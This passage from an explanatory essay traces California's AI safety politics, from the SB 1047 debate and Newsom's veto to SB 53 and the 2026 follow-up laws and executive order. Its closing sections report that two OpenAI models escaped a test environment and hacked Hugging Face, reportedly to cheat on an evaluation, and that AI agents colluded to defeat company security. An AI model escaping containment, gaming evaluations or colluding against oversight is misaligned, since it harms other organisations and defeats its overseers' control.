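Supporters, including one of Ball's readers, warned that if SB 1047 was rejected, its opponents could end up with a worse law passed in a panic. Mowshowitz wrote that opponents would like that law "a hell of a lot less". Calvin compared the likely reaction to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few national security officials might then make decisions on which strangers on Twitter could offer suggestions in 2024.

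Public opinion made the warning plausible. Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent in a poll with a neutral question that supporters and opponents had worked on together, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Ball conceded this was "a major risk" of his approach. But he expected Congress to act once models did something frightening, even without a catastrophe, and he thought a light law would lead to heavier ones in the meantime.

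Both predictions could be right. Suppose a catastrophe would lead to a panicked law that cost the industry $100 billion. If SB 1047 made a catastrophe two percentage points less likely, it would save the industry $2 billion on average. If the bill also made $20 billion of later restrictions ten percentage points more likely, it would cost the industry $2 billion on average. Nobody had good estimates of these probabilities. The calculation also leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill, who were the supporters' main concern.

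Another weakness of the warning was that SB 1047 would not have stopped legislators from passing a panicked law after a disaster, so the argument depended mostly on whether the bill would make a disaster less likely.

### Facts and principles

Ball said on the podcast that for him the "fundamental question" was whether AI would keep making very large advances every 18 to 24 months. He found some of the sceptics' arguments compelling, including a claim by Martin Casado of a16z that models only fit curves to their data and would therefore improve more and more slowly. Ball also thought a simplified federal version of SB 1047 might be good enough for a few years if powerful AI was coming soon.

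The firm a16z disagreed with the bill's supporters more on principle. Calvin said a16z wanted no liability for developing a model, only for misusing one. Better evidence of the danger would not necessarily change that position, because someone can believe an attack is likely and still think only the attacker should be liable.

Mowshowitz listed three good reasons to oppose the final bill: believing that AI posed no catastrophic risk, opposing nearly all regulation on principle, or thinking that AI's benefits justified releasing models even when the developer had been negligent. The first is a question of fact, and the other two are largely questions of value.

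OpenAI and Anthropic both expected very powerful AI soon, but they took different views of the bill. Ball thought they disagreed mainly about whether a state should regulate the risks of such AI.

Ball also criticized his own side. He called himself a classical liberal, but said there was "not a good classical liberal story" about how to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Some accelerationists proposed releasing such systems openly and letting them fight one another. Ball did not think that could be the plan, and feared it would end with a strongman imposing order.

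### Changes of mind

Some critics changed their minds when legislators amended the bill in August 2024. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had thought the bill went too far but called the new version "a very reasonable bill". Charles Foster, who had studied the text closely and suggested changes, decided it was "not a bad bill", though he would have preferred another approach. From the New World was more critical, writing that the bill had gone from "nuking silicon valley thrice, to only nuking it twice".

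Mowshowitz wrongly concluded in *AI #78* that Ball would always find a reason to oppose "any remotely similar California bill however well designed or light touch". In 2025, Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that Ball put the chance of the bill becoming law by the end of September at about 75 per cent.

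By then, new reasoning models had made Ball more concerned about AI, but SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, so his support for it does not mean he would have accepted SB 1047 in 2025. After the veto, he had proposed handling audits, whistleblower protections and transparency separately. SB 53 combined the last two and left out audits.

Alexander had doubted that weakening the bill further would win over any opponents. He replied to Ball's proposal with a socialist slogan, "That already was the compromise". He was partly wrong, since Ball approved of SB 53. But the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further changes.

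Anthropic also went from wanting to limit California's power to act before any harm occurred, in 2024, to proposing by 2026 that the federal government be able to block the most dangerous models in advance.

The lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about regulating catastrophic risks, because that law concerned discrimination by algorithms.

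## The veto, and how free-market critics received it

Newsom hinted at his veto before he announced it. At a technology conference in San Francisco in September 2024, he said he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He also worried publicly that SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect". On 17 September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket lowered the bill's odds of becoming law from 46 to 20 per cent.

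Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The final bill had won 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, so its supporters would have needed six more Assembly votes.

### Newsom's reasons

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) asked whether the law should cover models based on the cost and computing power of their training or on their actual risks. Free-market critics had also objected to the cost and computing criteria, mostly because they feared the law would cover harmless models. Newsom instead warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

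These two complaints call for opposite remedies. Legislators can raise a threshold that covers too many models, but they have to lower or drop one that misses dangerous small models. Somebody then has to test small models to find out which are dangerous, and much of that work would fall on the start-ups and open-source developers that SB 1047's $100 million floor had exempted.

Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe this was Newsom's real reason. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he pointed out that the governor had recently worried about the bill's effect on small companies and was now complaining that it did not apply to them. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been even more likely to fail. He suggested that concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambitions had really motivated Newsom. Newsom expressed the first of these in his veto message, where he wrote that the bill might curtail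 innovation.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

That is partly true of the enrolled text. Its duties depended on the model rather than the task, so a developer that trained a covered model only to sort its own email would still have had to write a safety protocol, run tests and hire an auditor. But the bill set no standard for how well the model sorted email. The developer would have had to consider whether the model could cause or materially enable a catastrophe, and could have used it for any task if the answer was satisfactory. Companies that only used someone else's model would have had none of these duties.

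Mowshowitz replied that the bill concerned only whether a model was safe to release, and that a developer was "in the clear" after release. This overstates the case in the other direction, because the annual audits, protocol reviews and incident reports would have continued.

SB 1047 did not consider where a model was used because its supporters were worried about deliberate misuse, and terrorists would not disclose that their use was high-risk. Newsom's approach, which does consider the setting, is better suited to accidents. If a power company used a small model to help run the grid, a mistake could cut off power to a city, and SB 1047 would have placed no duties on the company or the model's developer.

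Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a study of how its abilities and risks were developing. He mentioned work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. The objection was close to Dean Ball's rule that policy should react to known facts.

But Newsom rejected the conclusion that Ball and others had drawn from that rule. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, with clear and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He also disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. OpenAI had argued in August that such risks belonged to the federal government. If Congress did nothing, Newsom wrote, a California-only approach "may well be warranted", provided it was based on evidence.

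Wiener answered the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called any suggestion that it had no empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped shape it. He also said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. That complaint was fair about the size test, which had been in the bill since February.

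### What the critics praised

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth and "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). But Newsom had written that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

In his response for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer quoted the veto message selectively. He wrote that Newsom had rejected the bill because of "the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. He left out the first half of that sentence, in which Newsom warned that small models may be as dangerous as large ones. He also left out the passages about acting before a catastrophe and acting without Congress.

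The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, by one of Thierer's R Street colleagues, quoted a letter in which technology groups called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". The Pelican Institute considered the veto a small victory in a larger fight against a patchwork of state laws. The veto prevented one such law, but Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session and promised to work on more.

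CalChamber president Jennifer Barrera responded more carefully. She thanked Newsom but called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and offered to work with the state on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. She asked for clear definitions, consistency with national standards, advice from computer scientists, and better enforcement against uses of AI that were already illegal. A legislature could meet all four requests and still regulate large developers.

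Brian Chau's group, Alliance for the Future, celebrated the veto as a bipartisan success. Chau again argued that the law should punish the person who commits a crime. He compared the bill's treatment of modified models to punishing a carmaker because a customer mounted a machine gun on a car. The comparison works when the customer adds the dangerous part, for example by training a model on classified data, but less well when the model could already help with a weapon and the customer only removes the training that made it refuse.

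Some opponents who were not free-market critics wanted more regulation. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill would have shut out people building on open-source models, but that California could lead in regulating AI.

Share prices were a rough test of the warnings that the bill would harm the AI industry. Mowshowitz found that AI-related shares did not move substantially on 17 September, when the bill's chances fell, or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that investors had never expected the bill to do much harm, since serious damage to AI would have hurt the chipmaker Nvidia.

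The test can rule out only a large effect. Suppose investors thought the law would take 5 per cent off Nvidia's value. When the law's chances fell from 46 to 20 per cent, the share price should have risen by about 1.3 per cent (0.26 × 5), and by another 1 per cent after the veto. Changes of that size are easy to miss among a volatile share's daily movements. The prices of large listed companies also contain little information about start-ups or open-source developers.

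### The danger of regulating uses

Ball was pleased with the veto but worried about the reasons for it. The day after, he wrote in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom had been wise to reject a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". He pointed out that people had hardly debated its rules for data centres, which would have been a major subject in their own right. But he quoted at length the passages in which Newsom promised to regulate, and warned readers not to assume that the governor had given up on regulation.

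Ball feared "use-based" regulation, in which the government writes rules for the people who apply AI to particular tasks. A mild version would require a business to assess the effects of its software before using it for "high stakes" decisions. Ball expected officials to define that phrase so broadly that it covered almost everything valuable. He noted, for example, that official definitions of "critical infrastructure" include casinos and ballparks. An earlier order from Newsom already required companies seeking contracts with California to document all their uses of generative AI.

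Free-market critics had often said that the law should regulate uses rather than models, and Ball's warning showed that this slogan was ambiguous. The critics usually meant that courts and existing agencies should punish harmful conduct. Newsom's message could also justify new paperwork for every hospital, bank or employer that used AI in a sensitive setting. Such a rule could apply to thousands of businesses, whereas SB 1047 would have placed its main duties on a few developers.

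Thierer recognised part of this problem. He wanted policymakers to evaluate "actual AI use cases". But Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination does regulate uses, and he expected other states to copy it and warned that its assessments and audits would be costly.

AB 2013, which Newsom signed that year, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians, with a few exceptions for security and defence. It has no threshold for computing power or cost, so a small company that releases a modified open model may have to comply, even though SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

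Samuel Hammond, who had come to accept the final version of SB 1047, predicted that its opponents would regret rejecting a narrow bill. He thought Newsom now wanted one that covered all models, "big and small". Nancy Pelosi thanked the governor for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that Newsom had just criticised the exemption for small models.

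### Turning to Congress

Ball, Chau and a third co-author thought stopping one state's bill was not enough, and drafted a model federal law to override state laws like SB 1047, which they regarded as de facto bans on publishing open models.

Their draft included a "rebuttable presumption" that a user who misuses a model is responsible for the harm. The developer would share responsibility only if evidence showed that a failure of the model caused the harm. The rule would have given developers much more certainty than the reasonable care standard did. It would have been less useful to victims if the user was a terrorist who could not pay and had no reason to come to court and blame the model.

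The draft left states free to make their own rules on fraud, deepfakes and AI use in particular industries, such as medicine. It would therefore have blocked another bill like SB 1047 but not the use-based rules that Ball feared most. Its drafters expected established industries to fight any broader limit on state rules.

In 2025, the Senate failed to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now* cited Thierer's complaint that this failure had cleared the way for a "fear-based" agenda in Democratic states. According to Transformer, the three main frontier AI bills members of Congress had proposed by December 2026 would each create a federal regulator without overriding stronger state laws.

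### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's company, and Mowshowitz took her selection as a sign that the firm had won Newsom over and that use-based regulation would follow.

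The group's report, published in June 2025, did not confirm this. It recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) had used the same phrase to describe SB 1047 and urged legislators to preserve that part of the bill. The group also recommended basing policy on evidence and said the state should weigh transparency against security risks.

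Wiener was already carrying a smaller bill, SB 53. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to include public disclosure by the largest AI companies. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, credited the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
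| Safety plan | Detailed protocol, published with redactions | Kept as a published framework, with more freedom over its contents |
| Security against theft | Reasonable protections before training | Softened: companies describe their protections |
| Reasonable care and the ban on releases at unreasonable risk | Required | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
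| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Kept, but for fewer people |
| Enforcement | Penalties tied to computing costs, damages and injunctions | Softened: civil penalties for noncompliance |
| State board | Nine members, with power over binding rules | Dropped, with annual recommendations to legislators instead |
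| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Planned | Kept |

SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to publish its plan and tell the truth about it, so a company could comply with a weak plan that would have put it at legal risk under SB 1047. SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic requested without success in 2024.

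Some supporters of regulation were disappointed. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. He later wrote in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection.

SB 53 does not answer most of the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, its revenue test concentrates the main duties on large companies, and it has no special rules for models in hospitals or on power grids. It clearly addresses only the last of his four complaints, because the working group had by then studied the evidence. This supports Mowshowitz's view that Newsom would not have signed SB 1047 even with a lower threshold. It also fits the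 simpler explanation that Newsom objected more to the "stringent standards" than to how the bill chose which models they covered.

Free-market critics disagreed about the result, SB 53. Ball approved of it and later, while at the Foundation for American Innovation, joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out the law. John Bailey, who had welcomed the veto, wrote in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency was "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. CalChamber wanted changes, although SB 53 partly met its request for consistency with national standards by requiring developers to explain how they had used those standards.

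### SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack

New York and Illinois passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late, because the law should produce evidence that legislators can use later.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

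SB 1047 might have required a report, but only if the models were large enough and the event demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. A duty to report would have made limited difference, because OpenAI disclosed the hack itself. The requirement for reasonable security before training was more relevant because it covered "unsafe" changes and theft by skilled attackers. However, it was not written with a model attacking from inside in mind.

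OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

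OpenAI's request for more regulation from California fits the theory of regulatory capture better than anything the company did in 2024. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays", and an executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. But the hack also gave OpenAI an obvious reason to want better rules, so the possible advantage over competitors does not show that its concern was insincere.

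Newsom moved closer to the bill he had vetoed when he signed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), developers do not have to use these organisations, but an audit can count as evidence if someone later sues. A second law will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

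On 18 September, Newsom went further in *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). He cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that had worked together to defeat their companies' security. In 2024 he had said that regulation should be based on observed events of this kind. He told state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside AI companies, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch". Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047.

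The recommendations were due on 16 November 2026. An order to state agencies cannot by itself impose all of these duties on private developers, so some would need a new law. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a shutdown requirement in an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until 2028.
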